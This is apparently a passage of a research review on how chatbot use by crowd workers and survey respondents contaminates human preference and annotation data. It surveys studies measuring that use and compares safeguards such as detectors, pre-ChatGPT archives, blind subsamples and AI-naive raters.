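A longer comparison follows the same people for two years, though without random assignment. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back in September 2025 to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. The researchers showed them the old text before asking, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. Participants' judgements also weren't very consistent. Within a single task in 2025, the model a person rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

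The same people had also rated chatbot answers in 2023. In 2025 they talked to new models instead of rating those answers again, so comparing the two sets of ratings can't establish whether their taste had changed. Researchers could show them some of the old answers, with the old ratings hidden, and check whether the people whose chatbot use grew most had also changed their ratings most. The 2023 models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so their answers would be better for testing changes in taste for tone or wording than for length and headings.

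## Keeping reference data and raters free of AI influence

The frozen pairs in the previous section keep the models fixed while the voters change. A complementary proposal is to preserve human judgements made without AI influence and compare later ones with them. Researchers can usually keep AI out of a particular judgement if they are willing to pay for it, but finding a judge whose taste AI has not influenced is much harder.

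### How many crowd workers use a language model

Developers and researchers buy much of their human data from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the summaries came from a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

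The researchers had 128 summaries that people must have written without ChatGPT, because they came from a 2019 study that used the same task. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, which it did with 97–99% accuracy on held-back examples. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier gave 21 (46%) at least a 50% chance of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. With so few summaries, sampling error alone widens the range from 33–46% to 20–61%.

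The workers' keystroke records supported the classifier's labels. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, it labelled 10 as AI-written. The same test would be less reliable now, because a worker who has picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary since 2019 could look like one who pasted its output.

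Summarising is also an especially tempting task to hand to a chatbot. Raters who only pick the better of two answers may gain less from using one, so the figure doesn't directly apply to preference labels.

### What prevention achieves

A month later, some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 other workers to different instructions and obstacles meant to reduce model use. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

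Preventing AI use had drawbacks. Workers who were told not to use a model left more of the abstract's key terms out of their summaries, even in summaries that the classifier labelled as human. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs that someone has used a chatbot. Asking people afterwards is no substitute, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

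### What newer studies find

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

| Data collected | Platform | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk | Summarising | 33–46% |
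| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk | Privacy survey | 84% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Privacy survey | 8% |

The tasks and methods differ, so the table doesn't show that AI use fell on Prolific. The gap between the platforms in 2025 is more informative, because people on both took the same survey. Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to check their flags against, but the people they flagged answered differently from the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged people named a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the 153 others.

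None of 50 Prolific participants who were asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it, although the drop from four in 50 could be due to chance. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Other estimates vary with the method. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer. Xu and Malkin report that Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting text. This is an upper limit on AI use because people also copy text for other reasons.

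*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to identify AI-written answers in seven surveys. The model flagged 6% of answers from 2021 and 31% of answers from after ChatGPT's release. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged over 40% of the 2021 answers, which people almost certainly wrote themselves, so the rise is weak evidence that more respondents used AI.

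*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use, and six of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

An AI agent can also complete a survey with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents in at most 1% of responses on every platform except MTurk, where the figure was 11–16%. Even there, the answers looked more like those of older kinds of bots than those of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built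 its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could pass such surveys, objects that outsiders can't check the tool.

Independent detectors struggle with agents that imitate a particular person. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) improved on existing detectors by looking at a respondent's whole set of answers, since agents tend to write answers of similar length and skip fewer questions than people do. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human respondents, their method caught 28% of the agents. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would flag about three of them, along with about 50 people.

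### Scoring raters without knowing the right answers

Detectors of AI prose can't help when raters only click an answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score such raters even if nobody knows the correct labels. The method assumes that people who really read an item will agree with each other about things that a chatbot missed.

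The buyer of the labels has a chatbot label the items, then groups the items that got the same label. Within each group, the buyer measures how often a rater agrees with another rater on the same item, and subtracts how often their answers to different items match. A rater who copies the chatbot gives every item in the group the same answer. That answer is as likely to match the other rater's answer to a different item as to the same one, so the two rates cancel out.

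In an example with invented numbers, the chatbot chose answer A in every comparison in a group. A careful reader would choose A in 70% of them and B in the rest, and each honest rater agrees with the careful reader 90% of the time.

| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |
| A copier and an honest rater | 66% | 66% | 0 |
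| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Simply counting agreement would have ranked the two copiers highest.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 human comparisons of chatbot answers, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats who either copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On average, the method had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen real rater above a cheat, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, it was only slightly better than the best alternative.

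The method works best when the buyer uses the same chatbot as the cheats, but the buyer may not know which one the cheats use. It also can't reliably catch someone who forms their own opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's.

More importantly, the score doesn't show where a rater's taste came from. An honest rater who agreed with the buyer's chatbot about everything would score zero. If raters had all learned from a different chatbot to like bold type, their shared taste would raise their scores.

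### Archives from before ChatGPT

Old data are the easiest safeguard to use, because they already exist. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier depended on the summaries from 2019, and Wang and colleagues used three surveys from before 2020 as a guaranteed source of human answers.

Archives go out of date, though, because people ask about new things and their idea of a helpful answer can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Models may also have trained on a public archive, and can then reproduce its answers from memory without having learned the standard behind them.

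An archive is also less useful for tasks unlike those it contains. Wang and colleagues' detector needs only five known human responses as a reference, but it became noticeably less accurate when those responses came from a different survey. An early date also doesn't guarantee that preference labels are free of AI influence, since OpenAI's contractors were already ranking GPT-3's answers before ChatGPT existed.

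Old human labels can also be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had language models relabel samples from four existing datasets. Two experts then judged every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. The researchers concluded that 6–21% of the original labels in the samples were wrong.

But Nahum and colleagues kept every original label that the models agreed with. Their corrections could therefore only move the data towards the models' answers, even though the experts judged blind. Anyone who corrects an archive this way should also have experts check a random sample of the labels where the models and original annotators agreed.

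### New human data with a record of its origin

Researchers can instead commission new writing and record how each person produced it. The record might include keystrokes, pasted text, drafts and a statement about any tools used. Xu and Malkin recommend logging keystrokes, but this collects far more information about participants than their answers alone.

Discarding suspicious responses can make a cheap source of data expensive. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 per survey. If they had discarded the responses they flagged, each remaining one would have cost about $1.36 on Prolific and $7.66 on MTurk, before platform fees.

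A keystroke log shows that someone typed the words, but not whether they copied them from another screen, although Xu and Malkin point out that retyping would save little time. Supervised sessions would prevent copying but cost more. A supervised writer might still use "showcase" because ChatGPT made the word familiar, so data written by humans can still be influenced by AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

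When people judge each item before seeing the AI's suggestion for it, as in the study of teaching videos, that suggestion can't influence their first answer. This takes longer, and the researchers have to save the first answer separately so that the revised one doesn't overwrite it.

Having raters answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't protect them from what they learned on earlier items. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered before seeing the network's answer, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. Raters who compare chatbot answers also can't avoid seeing AI output before they judge, because that output is what they are judging. They can only avoid seeing another model's score or critique.

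### A random subsample without AI help

A team that uses pre-labels can withhold them for a random share of its items. Suppose annotators label 200 items blind and agree with the model on 60% of them. They label 800 with its suggestions and agree on 76%. Because chance decided which items were blind, differences in difficulty should average out, and the 16-point gap estimates how much the suggestions raised agreement. Its 95% margin of error is

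1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 800) ≈ 0.074,

or about 7 points, so the true gap is probably between 9 and 23 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small blind sample. With 400 blind items and 600 assisted ones, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, and an even split would hardly improve on that. The margin would be larger if a few annotators did all the work.

The team loses any time the suggestions would have saved on the blind items, but it can estimate how closely the model agrees with unaided people without pre-labels inflating the result. The gap between agreement on blind and pre-labeled items doesn't show which labels are better.

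Secret chatbot use would spoil the comparison. If annotators copied a quarter of their blind labels from the same model, agreement on the blind items would rise from 60% to 70%. The gap would shrink to 6 points, within the margin of error, and the team might conclude that its suggestions had no effect.

Carry-over would also reduce the gap if the same people labelled both kinds of item, so some annotators should never see the model's suggestions. If these annotators agreed with the model on 60% of blind items, and people who saw suggestions on other items agreed with it on 64% of blind items, the difference would be evidence of carry-over. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small requires about 2,300 independent judgements in each group.

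### Whether AI-naive raters exist

Annotators who see no AI suggestions while they work can still have been exposed to AI elsewhere. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people in the world. Some of the people who don't use its products every week use other chatbots, and many read AI text that others have sent or published. People who do online tasks for a living are probably more exposed than most.

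Non-users also differ from users in other ways. In the Prolific experiment, younger workers were more likely to use a model. If a panel of non-users disliked bold type, that might be because of their age rather than their lack of exposure. Matching users and non-users by age and education would help, but non-users may have avoided chatbots because they dislike that kind of writing.

An AI-naive rater also doesn't stay naive for long. Someone who compares 20 pairs of chatbot answers reads 40 answers in one session, and participants in the tissue experiments picked up a bias from 60 samples. If each person judged 20 pairs and then left the pool, a monthly check of 1,000 judgements would need 600 new people a year.

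Whether developers should use AI-naive raters depends on what they want to learn. A company that wants to know what its customers find useful should ask its customers, most of whom have plenty of experience with AI. AI-naive raters are useful as a comparison group, to show whether that experience has changed people's standards.

### Experienced users as detectors

Experience with AI helps raters check whether a human wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were written by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though they had no training or feedback. Only one of the automatic detectors in the study did about as well.

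Four people who rarely or never used the models for writing did little better than chance on the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. They tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overuse.

The study included only nine people, so it can't establish that using ChatGPT caused the skill at spotting AI text. Russell and colleagues found one person among their first five recruits who was excellent at it, then looked for four more with similar backgrounds, so editing experience may explain some of the difference. Individuals were also less dependable than the group. One of the five caught only 17% of articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model, and none after the researchers instructed the model to sound more human.

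A project that collects human-origin data could therefore have several experienced AI users screen the texts for AI-generated writing, and have people with little or no exposure to AI judge their quality. The screeners would still make systematic mistakes if they rejected texts by people who had picked up words that models overuse.

### What researchers keep now

Wang and colleagues have released a dataset that pairs the old survey answers with AI-written versions, and Veselovsky and colleagues have published the data from their Prolific study. Anyone can use these to test a detector, but neither shows which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, so they aren't a baseline for raters' taste.

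Some researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey avoid open platforms. One prefers a small in-house group of annotators, with regular random checks of their answers. Secret chatbot use is easier to prevent in such a group. But if its members grade chatbot answers every week, they soon become some of the raters most exposed to AI writing. A team that wanted an AI-naive comparison would have to record each member's chatbot use and rating history from the start, and keep recruiting people who had neither used chatbots nor rated their answers.
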